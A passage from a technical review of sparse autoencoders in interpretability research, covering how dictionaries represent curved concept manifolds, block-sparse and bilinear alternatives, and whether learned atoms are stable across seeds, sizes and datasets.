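Adding atoms always lowers the penalty, but only slightly after the seventh, so a dictionary of limited size may do better to use its remaining atoms elsewhere. If negative coefficients were allowed, two perpendicular atoms would also reproduce the circle exactly and would be the most compact description of its plane. But the absolute values of their coefficients would add up to 1.27 on average, so the penalty would still be lower with the seven atoms.

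### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, turned this kind of example into a general account in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds,

$$x = m_1 + m_2 + \dots$$

with one term for each concept present. If every manifold is a single ray, this reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. They don't claim that networks really satisfy the equation. They use it because it lets them state exactly what it would mean for an SAE to find a manifold.

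In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of atoms reproduces every point on the manifold. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. That number can exceed the number of ways to move along the manifold. For example, there is only one way to move along a circle or a helix, but a circle spans two dimensions and a helix spans three.

Their theorem gives three conditions under which an ideal encoder will capture a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions. The dictionary must contain $k$ atoms that span exactly the same subspace as the manifold. The dot product of any two atoms in the dictionary must be smaller than $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. The SAE's reconstruction error must also be small, and the error in capturing the manifold grows in proportion to it.

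For a circle, the limit on overlap is 1/3, so atoms must be at least 70 degrees apart. Tiling the circle with even seven evenly spaced atoms breaks this condition, because they are only 51 degrees apart and overlap by 0.62. The ideal encoder also selects atoms step by step and can use negative coefficients, unlike the encoder of an ordinary SAE. The theorem shows that capture is possible, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce it.

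Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, each atom is active only on its own patch of the manifold, so the active atom changes from one patch to the next. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. On the circle, twenty atoms with one active at a time would be shattering, and twenty with six active at a time would be dilution. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution worse for interpretability because the atoms are redundant and have no clear organization.

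They first tested SAEs on artificial data. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. To measure capture, they kept only as many atoms as a shape has dimensions and checked how much of that shape's contribution those atoms reproduced.

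The score was highest with about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share atoms, and with many more, the shapes became diluted. Exactly spanning four of these shapes would take ten or eleven atoms on average, so even the best setting was probably a compromise.

### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied how layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represents nine concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age, colour and year. They filled in sentence templates with different values of each concept and looked at the main directions in which the activations varied. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it, and years lay on a helix.

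They also checked that these shapes affect the model's output. They averaged the activations for successive ranges of a concept, such as bands of temperature, and moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" rose and fell smoothly. Later layers therefore respond to the position along the shape, although this doesn't show that they use its curvature.

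The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms and came in five designs. The ones Bhalla and colleagues analysed explained more than 85% of the variance of the activations overall, but they did not capture the concepts. On average, a concept's reconstruction kept improving as atoms were added well beyond the number of dimensions the concept spans, which points to dilution. Most atoms responded to a limited range of values, and their activation rose and fell smoothly across it. When the concept was years, some atoms were active on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

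The researchers chose these nine concepts for being continuous, so the concepts are not a random sample of what Llama represents. The researchers list five of them as lines or one-dimensional. A line can bend, but a linear dictionary could easily approximate one that is nearly straight.

A common complaint about SAEs is that dictionaries trained on the same activations often contain different atoms. This is expected on a manifold, because many tilings fit it equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the atoms matched poorly in general. But when they considered only activations from a single concept, the arrangement of its values was very similar across SAEs.

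The other complaint is that steering with a single atom is often weak or erratic. If an atom stands for one patch of a curve, adding it to an activation pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Suppose seven atoms stand for the days of the week on the circle, and an activation sits at Monday. Adding the Wednesday atom at full strength gives a vector that points at Tuesday and is 25% too long. At double strength, the vector points between Tuesday and Wednesday and is about twice the correct length. To reach Wednesday, one must also remove Monday, which requires knowing that the two atoms belong to the same circle.

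### Grouping the atoms afterwards

If a manifold's atoms are scattered through the dictionary, researchers need a way to find which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but this method can separate atoms that belong to the same manifold. Atoms that span a plane may be perpendicular, and atoms that cover distant parts of the same curve may also point in different directions.

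Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which atoms are active together. They set $s_i$ to 1 when atom $i$ is active and to $-1$ when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each atom is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct connection between two atoms, and it is zero when they are independent given all the others. Two atoms can therefore be active together often and still have zero coupling, if this happens only because both tend to accompany a third.

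The sign of the coupling also indicates how the dictionary represents a manifold. Couplings are positive between atoms that capture the manifold, because these atoms are active together, and negative between atoms that shatter it, because these exclude each other. In both cases, strong couplings identify the group. Unfortunately, the SAEs trained on Llama mostly showed dilution, which produces a mixture of signs and less distinct groups.

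In a small test with three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly. A simpler measure, how likely one atom is to be active when another is, also separated them, but similarity of direction did not. The researchers then applied the Ising method to a whole SAE without specifying which groups to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not known about, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They still describe this grouping as a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things at once obscure the pattern.

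### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of description. It studies line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text of fixed width, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

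In a dictionary of 10 million atoms, ten tracked the number of characters so far, each over a limited range. For instance, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. Two or three of the ten were active at a time, and together the ten closely reproduced the average activations for all 150 possible counts, though the reconstruction had slight kinks at the atoms.

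The average activations lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Moving an activation to another count's position in those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. A linear regression also predicted the count from the activation with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher who ran only the regression might have concluded that the count had a single direction.

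The curve explained a step that is awkward to describe with atoms. An attention head looks back strongly at an earlier word when the dot product of two vectors is large. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the line's width relative to the curve for the current count. In a simplified version with plain circles, let a count $c$ sit at angle $\alpha c$ and a width $w$ at angle $\alpha w$. After a rotation by $\delta$, the dot product is

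$$\cos\big(\alpha(w - c) - \delta\big)$$

The dot product is largest when the width exceeds the count by $\delta/\alpha$, whatever the width is, so the head detects that the end of the line is near. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to $w c$, which grows with both numbers and does not peak at any particular distance from the end.

One such head can't distinguish all distances, and after finding the first, the researchers correctly predicted they would find others with different offsets. Layers near the end of the model represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in roughly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

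Gurnee and colleagues think the atoms describe all this accurately but in a needlessly complicated way, and they call the extra effort a "complexity tax". If ten atoms represented the count and another ten the width, describing one of these heads would take up to 100 weights between pairs of atoms, whereas the rotation is a single operation.

But the atoms also led the researchers to the curve. They had first tried to work without a dictionary and made little progress. They hadn't known that the model represents the count and the width as separate quantities, or that it stores the width at the line breaks. Even with the dictionary, dozens of atoms seemed only vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on artificial text with known line lengths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the study on publicly available models, reports atoms with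 similar hill-shaped responses to position, and finds that automatic labels often missed what these atoms do in counting.

Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve in nearly the same way, including the gradual widening, which doesn't fit the idea that the choice of tiles is arbitrary. The agreement was not complete, since some ranges had several atoms that responded most strongly to different line widths. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the position of the first atoms and so of the rest. Olah had asked in Anthropic's July 2024 update whether a manifold might have a natural set of one-dimensional features. This curve may come close to having one, whereas an evenly filled circle has no starting point, so its atoms could sit at any rotation.

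### Blocks instead of single atoms

The most direct remedy keeps the weighted sum and changes what counts as sparse. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ atoms:

$$x = D_1 z_1 + D_2 z_2 + \dots + D_G z_G + e$$

Each $D_g$ now stands for a block of atoms and each $z_g$ for a vector of $b$ coefficients, which may be negative, but the decoder is still linear. In two of their three versions, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coefficient vectors and sets the others to zero. Coefficients within an active block are not pushed to be sparse. A circle then needs only one block of two atoms. The length of the coefficient vector gives the strength of the feature, and its angle gives the position on the circle.

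On artificial sums of manifolds, Fel and colleagues matched each true component with the block that best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the component's variance that block reproduced. They included a standard SAE and a model of local regions, in two versions:

| Method | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Upper limit | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse dictionaries (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 |
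| Local regions, decoded as a sum | 0.88 |
| Standard SAE | 0.53 |
| Local regions, as published | 0.38 |

The test favours blocks because the data exactly fit the assumption behind them. It also puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because the SAE's "block" is presumably a single atom, and one direction can account for at most half the variance of a circle, however good the rest of the dictionary is.

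For the vision model DINOv3, whose true components are unknown, they compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Some of those bits specify which blocks or atoms are active. Choosing 16 of 10,000 blocks takes about 168 bits. If each block has three atoms, choosing the same number of atoms individually, 48 out of 30,000, takes about 511 bits. But larger blocks need more bits for their coefficients, and the total was lowest with two to four dimensions per block. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

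Blocks also clarified how the vision network InceptionV1 represents curves. Researchers had known since 2020 that it has neurons that each detect curves of a particular orientation, and SAE atoms had filled in the orientations that the neurons missed. A single block covered every orientation. As a curve makes one full turn, the block's activation goes around once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. The double rotation explains why some of the neurons respond the same way to a curve and to that curve turned by 180 degrees.

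The drawback is that a single label can't describe a block. Its coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the atoms inside it changes nothing, so researchers have to run a further analysis to choose axes and then inspect the shape. They also have to set the block size in advance. The only real networks Fel and colleagues tested were vision models, and they suspect that blocks would be a poor fit for language, where features may depend on time or form hierarchies. Their best evidence for blocks therefore comes from a different kind of network than the one in which Bhalla and colleagues found dilution.

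### Regions, squares and repeated subtraction

A mixture of factor analysers, which Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply to language models, divides the space of activations into regions. Each region has a centre $\mu_r$ and a few directions of variation, the columns of a matrix $W_r$, so a point in region $r$ is approximately

$$x \approx \mu_r + W_r z$$

The region indicates roughly what kind of activation it is, and $z$ gives the activation's position within the region. The model can approximate a curve piece by piece, but it assumes that each activation comes from one region. If an activation contains both a day and a colour, the regions must cover combinations of the two, much as a dictionary needs extra atoms for combinations when features don't add.

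That is why the published version did badly on the artificial sums and improved greatly once Fel and colleagues decoded its subspaces as a sum. They treat this change as a rough fix with no coherent model behind it. Regions are easy to picture, but they don't add together, and addition is what makes a dictionary compact. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that a mixture of this kind explained about 55% of the variance, compared with around 85% for most of their SAEs.

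Bilinear autoencoders replace weighted sums of the activation's coordinates with weighted sums of their products. The simplest unit computes $(w \cdot x)^2$. A combined unit can compute

$$(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

which, for perpendicular $w_1$ and $w_2$, is the squared length of the activation's part in their plane. It stays the same all the way round a circle, so one unit can detect the whole weekday circle whatever the day. The standard model of a complex cell uses the same trick to ignore the phase of a grating. To find out which day it is, a researcher has to go back to the activation and look at its position in the plane.

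These models do use a linear dictionary, but for the table of all products $xx^\top$ and not for $x$ itself. If $x = u + v$, then

$$xx^\top = uu^\top + vv^\top + uv^\top + vu^\top$$

so two features that simply add in the activation also produce cross terms in the table. The table is the same for $x$ and $-x$, which means that it loses the overall sign. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, point out that the units can also give negative outputs and have no sharp boundary between on and off, so it is less clear than with an SAE which features are present.

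*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports that combined units reconstructed the products better than simple ones in every tested layer of the language model Qwen 3.5. Units with no limit on their complexity did better still, but they are much harder to interpret. Across different sparsity penalties, individual units agreed by only 15–50%, while the subspace they covered together agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The paper does not test whether changing a unit changes what the model does.

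Matching pursuit keeps single directions and changes only the encoder, which picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution, like the encoder Vompa tested. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed a version for features that form hierarchies. They tested it on artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which each had three more specific concepts beneath them. It recovered both levels as long as the concepts at each level didn't overlap too much. Standard SAEs tended to merge the specific concepts with the general ones.

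In four vision models, matching pursuit also explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. Each further step can only reduce the error, a guarantee that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces to work from 1993, so users can wait until after training to choose how many atoms to allow. But they can no longer compute a coefficient with a single dot product, because each one depends on which atoms were selected earlier. The atoms in the dictionary also overlap more, although those active together overlap less.

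Better inference doesn't make a circle easier to recognise. With seven weekday atoms and a point between Monday and Tuesday, slightly closer to Monday, matching pursuit picks Monday first. The residual is perpendicular to Monday, and the atom closest to that direction is Wednesday, not Tuesday. On average, two steps leave only 0.3% of the variance unexplained, but the code for this point is Monday plus a little Wednesday.

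A decoder could also include nonlinear terms for pairs of atoms. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) trained such terms, along with extra linear ones, to predict the part of a language model's activations that an SAE had missed. Together they reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear terms. This suggests that much of what an SAE misses doesn't require a nonlinear decoder, though the experiment wasn't about curved features and a different nonlinear decoder might do better.

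### A first step or a disguise

The counting study is the best argument for treating an ordinary dictionary as a first step. The researchers used its atoms to work out which quantities to look for and where, then used the curve to describe what they had found more simply. An atom that covers lengths around 40 characters may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a line is about that long.

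However, that success depended on a quantity the researchers could vary at will. They could generate text with any line length and average the activations for each count. Doing this is much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to put on a scale. The Ising method did find a group for scientific uncertainty, which is encouraging but only one case. If researchers don't suspect a curve, they may label each atom separately and mistake the list for the features the model itself uses, and good reconstruction would not reveal the error.

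The results with blocks suggest that the main problem is the assumption that every atom should be switched on or off separately, rather than the weighted sum. A block-sparse dictionary also reproduces an activation as a weighted sum, but it can keep a curved feature within a single block. An SAE's designer builds in the assumption of separate atoms before seeing any data. This criticism is narrower than saying that linear dictionaries can't describe curved features. One could test it by training both kinds of dictionary on the same language model and seeing which better predicts the effect of moving along a curve.

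## Whether the atoms are the network's own units

Good reconstruction does little to show that a dictionary's atoms are the units a network computes with. To support that claim, the atoms should be the same when someone repeats the training with a different random start, size or dataset, and the network should use them. Researchers have tested the first requirement much more than the second, and their results seem to conflict.

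### Known features and random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with known atoms. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When some atoms were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true atoms, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for every data point, recovered 43%. In the easier case where all atoms were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance.

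This problem may be harder than the one a real network poses. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the interference on each reading is $\sqrt{19/100}$, or about 0.44, compared with 0.11 for 50 features in 4,096 dimensions. Still, the result shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance even when most of its atoms are wrong.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three that they had partly prevented from learning:

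- In the frozen decoder, the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more, which keeps it within 37 degrees.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each atom responds to stay random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the atoms.

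The SAEs were scored on three tasks. The interpretability task had one language model describe an atom and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The probing task measured how well a single atom could identify a concept, such as a text's language. The editing task was to replace some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still said its people spoke French.

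The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On probing they reached 0.69 against 0.72, and on editing 0.73 against 0.72. (Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two.) But no single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
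| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining results don't show that the two methods perform equally well.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing depend on when an atom is active, and in the frozen-decoder baseline a fully trained encoder determines that. The soft-frozen version leaves a lot of room for learning, because an atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until the two overlap by 0.6. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02.

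Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit, which reduced the largest possible overlap from 0.6 to 0.44 and then 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68, and it was 0.56 with completely fixed atoms. Editing therefore depends somewhat on the learned directions. Probing hardly changed, perhaps because almost any concept will be tracked by some of the 73,728 atoms by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

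*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the network instead of the SAE. It replaces every weight in Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. Other versions keep the trained word vectors, or use the network as it was before training. As a control, the paper runs the trained network but gives every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

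In the largest model, interpretability scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find atoms for individual words, and these are easy to describe. But atoms in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A measure of how abstract the atoms are might therefore show whether an SAE has found something the network learned, which high interpretability scores don't show.

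### The same training with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initial weights. Each SAE had 32,768 atoms. They paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average overlap, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with an overlap of at least 0.7 in each.

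Only 42% of the atoms were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses features a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

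In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each atom is to reappear in another run by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data reduced the share of these rarely reappearing atoms only to about 8%.

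The unstable atoms were active less often and mostly responded to details of spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable atoms. Removing unstable atoms also worsened the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms to allow for their lower frequency.

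Although the individual unstable atoms didn't reappear, the subspace they covered largely did. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms described another run's unstable atoms almost as well as they described the atoms they came from. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a small simulation, in which they gave 80 features independent directions in 32 dimensions and put 20 more in a single plane. The atoms for the first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the atoms for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because an SAE can divide up a plane containing many features in many ways, just as it can with a circle.

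In GPT-2, however, the unstable atoms effectively fill about 60% of the 768 dimensions. Agreement on a region that large is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable atom arises this way.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important atoms were less likely than random ones to have a match in another run, though stable atoms may still matter more on average. They ranked atoms by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2 and four other models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

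The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Call this direction $v$, and let $u$ be any perpendicular direction. An SAE can reproduce $v$ with one atom, or with the pair

$$\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}$$

because the $u$ parts cancel. Another run may use a different $u$, and its atoms will then overlap with these by only 0.5. Removing one atom of a pair does a lot of damage because it leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled. So an atom can look very important to the model when much of its importance comes from how the SAE happened to split $v$.

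A TopK SAE limits the number of active atoms but not the size of their coefficients, so it does not favor the single atom over the pair. A penalty on coefficient size does, because it is 1.41 times as large for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 atoms that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%. When they instead removed $v$ from the activations before training and restored it afterwards, the share in the affected models rose to 73–99.5%. Even then, only 44–68% of atoms across whole dictionaries had a match, so most of the instability has some other cause.

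### Atoms that split further

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which the network does not determine. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, ask whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test completeness, they inserted atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Atoms that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 atoms had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest atom in a dictionary half the size overlapped with it by only about 0.3.

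They then trained a second SAE on the atoms of a large dictionary to test whether those atoms have parts. This "meta-SAE" represented each of the 49,152 atoms as a sum of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304 more basic atoms. An atom for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the atoms of ordinary dictionaries of a similar size, which suggests that larger dictionaries consist partly of combinations of the atoms in smaller ones.

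But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't prove that the network represents Einstein as a combination of other features. It might use a single feature for Einstein that points in a similar direction to its features for science and Germany because the subjects are related. Leask and colleagues tested only two models and are unsure whether a unique set of units exists. They suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

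### The atomic theory

If networks really were built from a fixed set of atoms, how much should we still expect dictionaries to vary? *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. In this version, some dictionary of $M$ atoms reproduces every representation in a model exactly, using at most $K$ nonzero coefficients per input, all of them positive. The atoms must also differ enough that no two such codes give the same vector, even approximately.

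Their first theorem shows that any dictionary of the same general kind that also reproduces every representation exactly needs at least $K$ active atoms. If such a dictionary has the same number of atoms as this one and the same limit on active atoms, the two differ only in the order of their atoms. If it has fewer atoms, some inputs will need at least $2K$ active atoms.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a pavement might save space by inventing one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "pavement".

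The argument requires that atoms which often occur together also occur apart. The theorem needs inputs for every possible set of $K$ atoms, with coefficients so varied that no finite list of inputs could be enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq's example of coloured shapes doesn't meet this requirement because no object in it is both red and blue, and the combined atoms are more economical there. Many combinations never occur in real text either, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

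The second theorem, called the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to reproduce the data exactly. If such a dictionary has the right sparsity and comes close to the lowest error possible for its size, it will contain good approximations of the most common atoms. A larger one will also contain approximations of some rarer atoms. The dictionary will approximate an atom well if the atom's frequency is large enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. The theorem also requires that no two atoms always occur together.

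The guarantee is modest. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that number is 64 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

A third theorem extends the principle to cases where one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "pet". It guarantees that the atoms are active at the right times, but not that their directions are exact.

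### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Such models turn a whole text into a single vector, usually so that other programs can compare texts. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on the vectors for 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that common atoms will persist as dictionaries grow. In dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, 73% of the atoms for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with an overlap of at least 0.7. When Peng and colleagues matched atoms by the texts that activate them instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

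If the atoms are the network's own units, dictionaries trained on different data should also share them. The researchers trained dictionaries with 16,384 atoms on each of five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match in another dictionary. For PCA components, the median share with a match was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similarity between the datasets alone probably doesn't explain the matches between atoms.

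The third prediction is more surprising. Researchers had often seen a general atom disappear in a larger dictionary and more specific ones take its place, and the theory says that the general atom should eventually come back. Peng and colleagues looked for atoms that matched labels at several levels of detail, for places, species and the first letters of words. On average, the best matches at every level were in the two largest dictionaries. The table shows how often the Gemini atom for an initial "a" was active on words with four different beginnings:

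| Atoms in the dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate atoms covered most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each also contained some of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary had both the general atom and the specific ones. However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active atoms as the largest. Most of this splitting may therefore come from limiting the number of active atoms too strictly, which would make it a flaw in how researchers train SAEs rather than a property of the network.

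### Whether the results conflict

All of the stability results use an overlap of 0.7 as the threshold, but they compare different things:

| Study | Networks | What changed | Atoms with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 42%, 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed, 96 runs | 52% in nearly all runs |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten language models | Seed | 44–68% |
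| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Size | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Data | 26–59% |

The figures are compatible. The highest come from fairly small dictionaries, which should contain mostly common atoms if the recovery principle is right. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement as dictionaries grew, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms were rarer than stable ones. The theory would predict this pattern if each dictionary had a reliable core of common atoms and a less reliable remainder. But it's hard to tell how much of the remainder consists of real atoms that a larger dictionary would recover consistently, because almost any failure to match can be blamed on the dictionary being too small.

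The threshold is also generous. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists measures of agreement from an average best overlap to Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, but even that rule accepts an overlap of 0.7. In the three-atom example, "green" and "green square" overlap by 0.71, so they would count as the same atom. Comparing activity is stricter in such cases. If a quarter of green things are squares, the two atoms' activity correlates at only about 0.5. The 60% and 66% that Peng and colleagues found by comparing activity are therefore better evidence than the 73% and 69%.

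Most SAEs failed on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, even though the data really were sparse sums. This doesn't contradict the recovery principle, which applies only to dictionaries that come close to the lowest possible error. The true atoms could have explained nearly all of the variance, so an SAE that explained 71% was far from the optimum. But the principle is less useful in practice, because nobody knows how far an SAE trained on a real network is from its optimum. It may also matter that Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, the only kind that did well on the artificial data. On real activations, though, the TopK version had no such advantage over the random baselines.

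Stability does separate trained SAEs from those baselines. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs start from unrelated random directions, and in each of them an atom turns as far as it can towards the same feature. The two atoms will overlap by only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, far below the threshold. The shared atoms in ordinary SAEs must therefore have moved much farther from their random starts, unless the SAEs began with the same ones. (Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, did begin from the same seed, so agreement between them may be misleading.)

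Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, but the automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score highly.

### Whether the network uses a stable atom

Even an atom that recurs in every run may be only a feature of the activations, in Chughtai and Bushnaq's sense, and not one the model uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish represented from used information. A pattern in the activations that comes from the data could recur across seeds and sizes as reliably as a feature the network relies on. Training on different datasets rules out patterns specific to one dataset, but not those that occur in most text.

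Agreement between networks has the same limitation. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms in their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries matched by activity. They suggest that different models may share a common set of atoms, but two models trained on similar text could also have learned the same patterns from that text.

Whether the network uses the atoms is especially hard to test in the models they chose. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer takes it as input, and an atom's effect on the rest of the computation can't be measured there. They suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory.

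Gerasimov and colleagues measured an effect on later layers, and found that removing stable atoms harmed the model's predictions more than removing unstable ones. But removing anything that accounts for a large part of an activation is likely to do harm, whether or not it is one of the network's own units. A better test would start with atoms that recur in nearly every run and construct a second set of different directions that spans the same subspace. Researchers could then change the activations in ways that neither set was fitted to, and see which set describes the network's response more simply and accurately.

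## How well dictionaries preserve behaviour and serve practical tasks

A linear dictionary can be a workable approximation even if its atoms aren't the network's own units. If it is, the network should still work when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations, and the atoms should help people do some tasks better than they could with simpler tools.

### Running the network on reconstructions

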